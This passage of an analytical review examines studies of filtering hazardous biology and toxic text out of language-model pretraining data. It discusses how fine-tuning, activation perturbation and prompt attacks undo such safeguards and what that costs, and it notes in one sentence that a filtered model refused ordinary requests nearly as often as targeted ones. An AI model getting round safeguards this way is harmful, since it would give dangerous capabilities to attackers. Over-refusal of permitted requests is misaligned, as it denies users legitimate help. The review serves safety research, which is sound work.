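| none | none | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% | 56.05% |
| blocklist | blocklist | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% | 55.53% |
| blocklist | classifier | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% | 57.88% |
| classifier | classifier | 43.91% | 78.35% | 51.81% | 55.41% | 57.37% |
| classifier | blocklist | 43.16% | 77.20% | 48.86% | 55.67% | 56.22% |

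The averages differ little, and three of the four filtered models score higher than the unfiltered one. Most of the gain comes from LAMBADA, which is poor evidence of a benefit from filtering because its scores shift so easily. The unfiltered model scored 47.08% on it in this comparison but 51.87% in another table of the same paper, a difference O'Brien and colleagues do not explain. The practice on multiple-choice questions, which had nothing to do with completing passages, then raised the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score by almost ten points. Without LAMBADA, all five averages lie between 58.3% and 59.2%.

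MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points under the strictest filter, and by almost the same amount for the other model annealed on blocklist-filtered text. The blocklist removes nearly twice as many annealing documents as the classifier does, and many of them are scientific, so a small loss on an exam-style test is expected.

Unless it is noise, the 1.7-point fall probably comes partly from subjects other than biology. Only four of the 57 subjects are close to the filtered material: virology, medical genetics, high-school biology and college biology. If all subjects counted equally, those four would have to drop by an average of 24 points to account for the whole fall, which would take a model that started at 50% almost down to chance. According to the paper's abstract, filtering caused no observed harm to unrelated abilities, but according to an appendix, the blocklist alone lowers average general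 performance by less than one percentage point.

### What one training run per setting can show

Two models trained on the same text will score differently, because each starts from different random weights and may see the text in a different order. To account for this, researchers usually train several models per setting and compare the averages. O'Brien and colleagues give scores for one model per setting. Their pretraining runs already used up a computing contract worth $476,000.

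The limited number of questions is another source of error. A score near 40% on 868 questions has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 868), or about 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.4 points if one treats them as independent. The four filtered models differ from one another by at most 2.8 points on multiple choice and 2.3 points on cloze, which is too little to show which filter is best. Sampling error may also explain why the strictest filter did not have the lowest multiple-choice score.

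On WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model scored 6.2 to 9.0 points above the filtered models on multiple choice and 9.6 to 11.9 points above them on cloze. The list of released checkpoints suggests that the four filtered models come from two pretraining runs, each annealed in two ways, so they are not four independent repeats. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large in the same direction on both tests. One run per setting is enough to show that the filter lowered WMDP-Bio scores, but not to establish a side effect of one or two points.

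The results table has no row for the model whose classifier used a threshold of 0.5. The model is public, so anyone could measure its score, which would help show whether a developer could get most of the benefit while discarding far less text.

### Harmless biology

A filter aimed at dangerous biology could also weaken a model's knowledge of the ordinary biology that students and doctors need. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported MMLU results in two parts, one with 53 subjects outside biology and one with only high-school and college biology. They published these results in a bar chart without the numbers. They describe the effects of filtering on the general tests as minor, but their statement that they saw no net loss applies only to abilities outside biology.

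The chart leaves virology and medical genetics out of both parts because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. This makes sense if the aim is to test whether knowledge of clearly harmless biology survives filtering. But the chart therefore omits the subjects that a filter for dangerous viruses is most likely to damage, including much that a vaccine researcher would want a model to know.

### Anthropic's experiment

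At about the same time, in August 2025, Anthropic reported the effects of removing text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Like O'Brien and colleagues, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, and they gave both models in each pair the same number of documents.

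They first compared six ways to identify harmful documents. The method that took the least computation was a search for the names of dangerous substances and similar terms. Another method, holdout loss, used two language models, one of them specialised in hazardous text. If the specialised model predicted a document much better than the ordinary one, the document was probably hazardous. The most accurate method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content and ask it to judge each document.

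Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents on which to compare these methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless examples by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the model that does not refuse requests wrote harmful examples by answering WMDP questions. On these texts, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the smaller model instead.

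Chen and colleagues then trained models on data from three versions of the filter. Adding the list of names to the small classifier made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted Claude as a second check produced models that scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than matching unfiltered models, even though the prompted Claude had ranked first on the synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. This result is a strong reason to distrust a filter's accuracy on labelled examples until someone has trained a model on the filtered data.

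The small classifier worked better on its own. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%. They measured the drop as a share of above-chance accuracy, as in the calculation above, which gives (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7, or 33%. They found no significant drop in performance on general MMLU questions, MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, prose, code or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. Filtering too aggressively mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology. That supports the worry that filtering also removes harmless science, but suggests that a well-chosen threshold can avoid most of the damage.

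The 33% figure sounds more impressive than the 2.9-point difference it is based on. The unfiltered model showed little knowledge to begin with, considering that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the biology part of WMDP. If ±0.4 is a standard error, the true figure could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%. Chen and colleagues also chose their threshold after seeing how different thresholds performed on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is.

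The experiment is still useful because a different team, using a different filter, got a result in the same direction as the EleutherAI comparison. The two percentages cannot be compared, because the models, filters and questions all differed. Chen and colleagues call their model "medium" but did not disclose its size or how much text they removed, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. They left fine-tuning attacks for future work.

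### Filtering toxic text

Developers have long filtered pretraining data to make models less abusive, but the evidence for this kind of filtering is less encouraging. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step.

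As the share of 4chan text in the training data rose, the base models produced more toxic text, but they also became better at detecting toxicity and easier to detoxify. Li and colleagues detoxified them with inference-time intervention, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activations away from the toxic side while the model writes. With strong steering, models trained on about 10% 4chan text produced the least toxic output, less than the model trained only on clean text.

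Li and colleagues explain this by the way a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts have to share directions, and they measure how much concept i shares by its entanglement:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where vᵢ is a vector of length 1 that represents the concept. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and a value near 1 means that it almost coincides with another concept. When N concepts share M dimensions and N is larger than M, the highest entanglement cannot be less than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). Their toy network had 12 concepts in four dimensions, which gives a minimum of 0.43. In practice, most concepts had an entanglement of about 0.8. A concept with few training examples was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as they added examples.

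If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model trained on very little toxic text will represent it in almost the same direction as something harmless, so steering the model away from toxicity will damage the harmless concept too. Experiments with Olmo-1B gave this idea some support. Simple classifiers that used the model's attention heads distinguished toxic from harmless text slightly but reliably better when the training data was 25% 4chan text than when it was clean.

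This finding is a weaker argument against filtering when the model can be downloaded, because the steering happens while the model runs and a user who wants toxic output can leave it off. That user gets the base model, and the base models became steadily more toxic as Li and colleagues added 4chan text. Their result is most relevant to developers and users who want the model to behave well.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also argue against simple removal. They trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on web text they had scored from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. They worried that discarding harmful pages would also remove useful information, so they had a language model rewrite the pages with explanation and context. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. They turned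 the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into moral lessons. They also inserted a special tag near harmful passages, so that a program could steer the finished model away from continuations likely to contain the tag.

The full set of measures cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. This reduction does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the measures also included rewritten text, refusals and tags. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two teams (Maini and colleagues, and Li and colleagues) found that, after safety training, models trained on filtered data were sometimes less robust to certain prompt attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

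### Knowledge and propensities

This seems to conflict with the biology results, where the filtered models did worse on what the filter targeted and stayed worse under attack. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge, meaning precise facts found in few documents, from propensities, meaning general tendencies such as using abusive language or going along with a harmful request, which require no precise facts.

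The proposal is plausible. A model cannot easily infer which mutation changed a particular virus if it was not trained on the relevant papers. But it can produce rude text without training on 4chan, because ordinary novels and news reports contain insults and quarrels. Likewise, a model that has learned to follow instructions in general can attempt harmful ones without special training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the claim about propensities on two instruction-trained models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material and the other on unfiltered text. They attacked both models using prompts containing examples of compliance, optimised strings of characters, disturbances to the internal activations, and five passes of fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples. GPT-4o then graded the replies to 250 other harmful requests on whether the model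 tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

On average, the filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples. Circuit breaking worked well against these attacks. The result fits the proposal, but it comes from one pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that much larger models would behave the same way.

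A simpler explanation is that toxic text is more common and more varied than dangerous virology, so more of it gets past a filter. If so, the filter is at fault, not the nature of propensities. The existing experiments are not enough to establish which explanation is right, because hazardous biology is both precise and rare, while toxicity is neither. The biology and toxicity experiments also differed in model size, in the filter and in whether the models had learned to follow instructions. O'Brien and colleagues still present their proposal as speculation in the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, which omits an earlier sentence predicting that filtering can build robust safeguards against unwanted knowledge.

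Image generators provide some indirect evidence. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that removing unsafe pictures from the pretraining data made these models safer with almost no loss of quality. The FID score, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, was 28.1 with full filtering and 27.9 without it. But a model trained only on pictures that four separate judges had all rated safe produced unsafe images 13.6% of the time, apparently by combining harmless material. Fine-tuning on another safe collection raised the rate of unsafe images in every model tested, whereas harmless fine-tuning did not restore hazardous biology knowledge in the filtered language models.

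If propensities are hard to remove by deleting training text, a developer can try adding text instead. According to *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a post by a long-standing advocate of this approach, Anthropic now trains Claude on many documents in which an AI assistant does the right thing in morally difficult situations. Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages and refusal dialogues serve a similar purpose.

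A direct test of the distinction would separate precision from rarity. Researchers could remove from one corpus exact facts that appear in millions of documents, such as the events of a famous war, and from another a behaviour that appears in very few. They would then train models of the same size on each corpus and try to restore what was missing. If the facts were hard to restore and the behaviour came back easily, precision would be the better explanation. If the opposite happened, filtering would depend mainly on how completely a developer can find the text, and rare propensities would be reasonable targets too.

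## Fine-tuning and retrieval tests on filtered language models

A downloadable model's test score at release matters less than its score after someone has tried to restore the missing knowledge. To find out how hard restoring it is, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by fine-tuning them on papers about biological threats, fine-tuning them on unrelated text, and interfering with their internal activations. They also tested whether a filtered model can use hazardous information included in the prompt. In most of these tests, they compared the filtered models with the unfiltered model and a circuit-broken version of it.

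### Fine-tuning on the hazardous papers

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP-Bio forget set, the papers from which they had built the filter. Each run made two passes over the papers, a total of about 305 million tokens in roughly 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only LoRA adapters. Mixing in Wikipedia text did not make the attack stronger.

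An attacker could hardly hope for better data, at least for passing this test, because the WMDP-Bio questions came from those papers.

All the models improved. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training, whereas the filtered models learned slowly. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. The paper plots the scores as curves without listing the final values, so it is hard to tell how much of the original gap (roughly 8 to 12 points, depending on the filter and the test) the attack closed.

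The curves show the average of the four runs. An attacker would choose whichever method worked best, so averaging over two methods probably understates the threat. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could get out of the models, and they think other attacks would probably do better.

### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The second attack used the same settings but with text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so it required no hazardous data. Ordinary users do something similar when they adapt a model to their own documents, so the attack also tests whether a safeguard can fail by accident.

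Circuit breaking soon stopped working under this treatment, probably because general training disturbed the added adapters but left the underlying knowledge in place. The filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change, presumably because those models had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

I find this the most convincing of the fine-tuning results.

A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own reports is unlikely to restore the missing biology knowledge by accident, and a malicious user who has no relevant text cannot restore it by fine-tuning either. Refusal training and circuit breaking don't provide either of these assurances.

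### Perturbing the activations

A model's activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations at five layers so that a model would answer 32 practice questions correctly. They then applied the same changes while the model answered the test questions. This attack does not change the weights, so it should reveal knowledge that the model has but does not normally use.

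The attack had little success against the filtered models on cloze questions, where the model never sees the four choices together, but it was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. The best defence there was circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, perhaps because that method trains the model against disturbances of this kind.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack relied on a general trick for picking among four answers. If it had uncovered real knowledge of biology, the cloze scores should have risen too. Their explanation is reasonable, but the cloze test is not very sensitive for models of this size, so the attack could have uncovered some knowledge without raising those scores.

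Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing worked examples. The combination was at most slightly better than filtering alone at resisting fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the combined model can therefore expect to remove the circuit breaking with a little training, leaving only the filtering.

### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the forget papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one that replaced the advanced material with nonsense about basic cell biology. They then mixed these texts into the annealing data of filtered models. They had expected this to work because Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents.

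The false papers seemed to slow the fine-tuning attack slightly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests they gave no benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Since false statements cannot teach a model true facts, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the texts helped the model exploit clues in the questions by making it more familiar with biological language. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that did not form a coherent false belief.

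If text without correct facts can raise a WMDP-Bio score, then part of the rise after fine-tuning on the real papers may also come from better guessing rather than from learning virology.

### Answering with the passage in the prompt

Filtering affects what a model stores in its weights, but it should have much less effect on the model's ability to use text in its prompt. Many current systems can search for documents and add them to the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the forget set. They asked each model the questions with and without the corresponding abstract.

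The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. O'Brien and colleagues think the small remaining difference may arise because the best answers draw on both the abstract and the model's own knowledge. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even when the abstract contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from.

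O'Brien and colleagues then combined the two attacks, fine-tuning each model and giving it the abstract. None of the defences withstood this. That follows fairly directly from the earlier results, since fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the information that filtering removed.

It is less clear how much real-world danger the test indicates, because every prompt contained exactly the right abstract, which a real user would have to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the information could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is weaker for someone who can find a virology paper but needs a model to explain it.

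The test does not settle whether a filtered model could do that. According to the paper, the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, but Claude was prompted to write PhD-level questions requiring deep understanding and solid background knowledge. The high scores of a fairly weak 6.9-billion-parameter model suggest that most of the questions were easy with the passage at hand. Finding a sentence in an abstract is much simpler than explaining a method or correcting someone's mistakes.

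O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could use the same result by serving a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what users put in the prompt.

### Steps, tokens, computation and money

Researchers measure the fine-tuning needed to undo a safeguard in several units, and the choice of unit can make the same attack look large or tiny. The table compares one run of the main attack with the model's original training.

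| Measure | One fine-tuning attack | Training the model | Attack as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 131,130 | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.06% |
| Computation | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.06% |
| Processor time | about 10 H200-hours | 15,632 H100-hours | 0.06% |
| Cost at $5 an hour | about $50 | about $78,000 | 0.06% |

The attack ran for about a thirteenth as many steps as the original training, but in every other unit it was less than a thousandth as long. This is because each step of the original training processed about 4.2 million tokens, while each step of the attack processed about 30,000.

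Step counts are also hard to compare across studies because the number of examples per step varies. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies of fine-tuning attacks, the longest of which ran for 3,000 steps. Tests of TAR, a safeguard that trains a model against simulated attacks, ran for at most 500 steps but used up to 128 examples per step, or up to 64,000 examples counting repeats. O'Brien and colleagues ran 10,000 steps with 16 examples per step, or 160,000 examples. That is 20 times as many steps as in the TAR tests, but only 2.5 times as many examples. Their attack was still the largest on the list by either count.

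Tokens avoid this problem, but they ignore the size of the model, and a token costs more to process in a larger one. Computation takes account of both. By the usual 6PD formula, one attack comes to

6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The table uses the same formula for the original training, so its figure is lower than the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP that O'Brien and colleagues report, which includes the compute used to recompute results.

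The figures for the attack's processor time and cost come from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a 2026 paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The 2026 paper treats this as the total for all four runs, or 34 processor-hours, and assigns close to 10 of them to a single run that updates all the weights, which comes to $50 at $5 per hour. O'Brien and colleagues also reported the 15,632 hours for the original training, which the table prices at the same rate.

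The amount of computation supports this reading. To perform 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations in 10 hours, a processor must average about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ per second, roughly 35% of the peak Nvidia quotes for the H100, which is about as fast as the H200. That rate is ordinary for fine-tuning. If each run had taken 34 processor-hours, the rate would have been only about 10% of the peak. Even then, the run would have cost only $170.

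A price is easy to understand, but it goes out of date as hardware improves and rental rates change. The $50 estimate also leaves out the attacker's time, failed attempts and the work of collecting the papers.

### Whether the attack restored the lost knowledge

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) states that recovering the performance that filtering removed takes up to 10,000 steps or 305 million tokens, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues, who ran the attack, instead report that their models resisted the same amount of training.

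The 2026 paper cites O'Brien and colleagues for this claim and reports no language-model experiments of its own, so the disagreement is over how to describe a single set of results.

The two papers may disagree because they measure durability differently. O'Brien and colleagues fixed the amount of training and measured the gap that remained. The 2026 paper measures how much training a filtered model needs to match the unfiltered model. *DETER* (2026), which studies a different way to suppress knowledge during pretraining, also measures durability by the amount of fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model.

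In the second method, the unfiltered model gets no extra training, so its score is a fixed target. In O'Brien and colleagues' charts, the unfiltered model gets the same fine-tuning as the others and also improves. Suppose fine-tuning raised a filtered model from 25% to 36% and the unfiltered model from 36% to 41%. The filtered model would have recovered by the 2026 definition but would still be five percentage points behind the fine-tuned unfiltered model.

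Comparing a filtered model after further training with the unfiltered model's original score shows how much work the filter adds for an attacker, because an unfiltered release would have provided that capability from the start. Comparing the two models after equal training shows whether the filtered model remains at a disadvantage.

O'Brien and colleagues do not specify which version of the unfiltered model they are comparing against when they write "noticeably worse", so it is unclear whether the filtered models reached its original score. They ran the experiment and do not report a full recovery, so I would treat $50 as the cost of the attack they carried out. Full recovery could cost more.

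The difference hardly matters to an attacker who has suitable papers, because recovery would still cost only about $500 if it took ten times as much training. But the model might learn less from each additional pass over the same papers, so a longer attack could need more text as well as more computation.

### Whether data is the real obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation required will not stop many people. They think someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They expect the difficulty to be getting good data. Because the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost more than $200,000 to make, they conclude that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get a good deal of expert help.

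The $200,000 is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay. It covers the evaluations as well as the text, and specialists had to write 1,273 questions for the biology test alone. WMDP also includes material on cybersecurity. An attacker who wants to fine-tune a model on biology needs neither the questions nor the cybersecurity material. O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of the part an attacker would need at tens of thousands of dollars, but they do not explain how they arrived at that figure.

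The WMDP team's contribution was to select existing papers from PubMed. That selection matters a great deal to someone building a filter or a test. It probably matters less to an attacker, because this kind of fine-tuning only requires the model to predict the next token and needs no labels. Irrelevant papers waste some computation, but an attacker can afford a lot of waste at $50 for 305 million tokens. If only one paper in ten were relevant, covering the same amount of useful text would cost about $500, although the extra material might also make the training less effective.

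The argument has a more general difficulty. The pretraining corpus came from the public web, so whatever the filter removed was available to other people when the corpus was collected. Filtering would not have affected information that was never public, because that information would not have been in the corpus.

Public information can still be hard to assemble, because it may be scattered over millions of pages and a person who knows little virology may not recognise what matters. O'Brien and colleagues used papers that closely matched the test, whereas a real attacker would have to choose papers without knowing which facts they would need. Website owners can also take material down after a developer has collected it. The 2026 paper leaves the cost of finding and sorting data out of its estimates. It defends this choice for protein sequences, which are mostly public, but accepts that other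 kinds of data may be harder to get. It also notes that some actors may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

These points make it plausible that data is a real obstacle for amateurs. They give much less reason to expect it to stop a trained biologist, who would know where to look but would also need the model less.

O'Brien and colleagues leave measuring the size of the obstacle to future work. They tested one carefully selected collection of papers. Repeating the attack with fewer papers, or with papers a non-specialist found by searching, would show how quickly the results get worse as the data gets worse. Because the computation costs about $50, nearly all the protection that filtering offers against fine-tuning depends on the size of this obstacle.

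### Whether a model could infer what was removed

Another objection is that an attacker may not need any data, because a model that has learned general chemistry, physics and biology might be able to derive the hazardous knowledge. Pieces of that knowledge may also remain in news reports, fiction and harmless papers, and a capable enough model could combine them. A user might obtain it by describing the desired effect without naming the hazard. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove so much science, or weaken the model's reasoning so badly, that few people would want the model.

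One reply is that much of the missing knowledge consists of experimental results. One WMDP-Bio question, for example, is about which mutations researchers observed in a particular animal study. General principles might suggest some candidates, but researchers had to run the experiment to learn which ones appeared. Other knowledge is easier to derive. A model that understands general laboratory methods might suggest a solution to a problem without having read the paper that first described it. Filtering should therefore withhold specific findings more effectively than methods and troubleshooting, which may matter just as much to someone trying to do harm.

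A second reply is that language models are poor at this sort of discovery. This defence can only be temporary, because developers are working hard to remove that weakness.

The *Deep Ignorance* results slightly support filtering on this point. The filtered models had trained on plenty of general biology and still scored at about chance on the cloze questions, so they were not inferring the answers. But the models were small and the test did not let them write out any reasoning, so their failure to infer virology is weak evidence about what a much larger model could do if it worked on a problem at length.

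The closest thing to a direct test used protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives. Researchers then fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This raised the correlation between its predictions and measured effects in viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model.

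The unfiltered model also improved when the researchers fine-tuned it on the same measurements, and it remained 0.091 ahead of the filtered model. Judging by the published figures, the gap before fine-tuning was about 0.116, so equal training narrowed it by only about a fifth. On a separate set of 16 viral tests, the filtered model closed 33% of its gap to the original unfiltered model.

Related knowledge therefore replaced some of what the filter had removed, but it also helped the unfiltered model. Larger filtered models also predicted the effects of viral mutations better, even without training on viral proteins, but they gained only about a third as much from the increase in size as unfiltered models did. The researchers conclude that their models needed data from a viral family to predict its sequences well and did not readily generalise from other families.

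This is some evidence against the objection that general knowledge easily fills the gap. But the objection is worrying for language models because they can recall a relevant principle, apply it and check the result in writing, which a protein model cannot do. A developer who filtered the data for a large model trained to reason step by step would have to test directly whether it can infer the missing knowledge, using questions that avoid the usual terms and giving it enough room to work out an answer.

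## Other training methods tested against document filtering

Document filtering discards much harmless text, and someone with suitable papers can teach the model the missing subject for very little money. Researchers have tried four other methods to improve on one or both of these points: removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, confining the hazardous knowledge to parameters that they later delete, training the model against the hazardous text, and teaching it false facts. Most of the experiments used a harmless subject, often medicine, as a stand-in for a hazard. Because small models do badly on exams, the researchers mainly measured the loss on text about the subject. A higher loss means that the model predicts the text less well.

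### Removing tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They tried to remove medicine, which they defined to include virology and immunology, while keeping the rest of biology.

They chose to filter tokens because medical and harmless text often share a page. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore discards about one harmless token for every medical one, and still leaves medical passages on many of the pages it keeps.

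Training a token classifier requires text with every token labelled. The researchers produced these labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one topic. They used an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four standard deviations above their mean or higher. They then labelled neighbouring tokens as medical if at least one medical feature was active there, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. This labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical, rather than only "catheter".

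Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses the text before and after each token, which it needs to tell a computer virus from a biological one. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.894, against 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, the model O'Brien and colleagues used to classify documents. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain errors.

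Rathi and Radford used the labels in two ways. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text as context, but the model does not learn to predict them:

loss = −Σ (1 − mₜ) log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other. In removal, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never trained on it even as context.

One experiment compared token and document filters of different strengths on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two methods weakened the models equally in medicine, token filtering weakened them less in biology.

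### How token filtering changes with model size

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford measured it by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss on medical text. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

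The figure of 7000 seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the data, which makes it less certain. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size, and the smallest model in the comparison used about (61/1,816)², or 1/890, of the largest one's computation. A model using 1/7000 would be smaller than any of the unfiltered models compared. The exact number does not affect the finding that token removal does far more damage to medical knowledge than document filtering.

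Other tests gave similar results. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute.

They also measured how many tokens of PubMed papers each 1.8-billion-parameter model had to be fine-tuned on to match the unfiltered model's medical loss. The baseline was RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject. Document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, and loss masking took 3 times as many. Token removal took 13 times as many, or about nine times as many as document filtering.

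For every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to recover the targeted knowledge. This share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning increased with model size. A larger filtered model starts further behind on medicine but needs relatively less fine-tuning to catch up, probably because larger models learn more from each example.

Token removal also made refusal training work better. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-removal model refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that, to learn refusal, a model with no medical training only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, the filtered models were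 poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, so a developer cannot save much effort by filtering only the later stages. They also found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole documents was only slightly worse as a filter than one trained on the autoencoder's labels, so a team could probably do without the autoencoder, the most elaborate part of the pipeline. The labels still need to be accurate, because when the researchers flipped some at random, even a small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably.

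### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Every filter misses some unwanted text, which can then change any parameter in the network during ordinary training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on the unwanted text but controlling where the network stores what it learns. Examples with a certain label change only a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

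Their most useful finding was that a model tends to store what it learns from related text in the same part of the network, even when some of that text is unlabeled. In a model of 303 million parameters, they confined learning about the token "California" to one dimension of the activations in the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas", "Sacramento" and "Los", although the researchers had not confined learning about any of those. They call this effect absorption. If it also works for hazardous text, the deletable part of the network will absorb some of the knowledge from documents that the classifier missed.

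Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a stricter version, called selective gradient masking. They divided the parameters into a small "forget" part and a large "retain" part. For a document labelled as hazardous, the update is

(∇θ_forget, ∇θ_retain) → (∇θ_forget, 0),

so the retain part does not change. For some of the documents labelled harmless, they switched the forget part off, so that the network learned to manage without it. All other documents updated everything.

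Researchers first trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. The forget part, which was meant to hold the Spanish and be deleted after training, was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer. In one test, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the retain part. If a document filter had missed the same text, all of it would have counted as leakage. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but that range is far too narrow to predict leakage in a large model.

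A more realistic test of gradient masking removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Gradient masking reduced this knowledge more than filtering out all biology articles did, and more than a wider filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. It also reduced general ability by as much as cutting training computation by about 5% would. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million after the biology-only filter, 92 million after the wider filter and 13 million after RMU. Gradient masking therefore works better than filtering when documents are missed, but it is no harder to undo.

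### One model with several removable subjects

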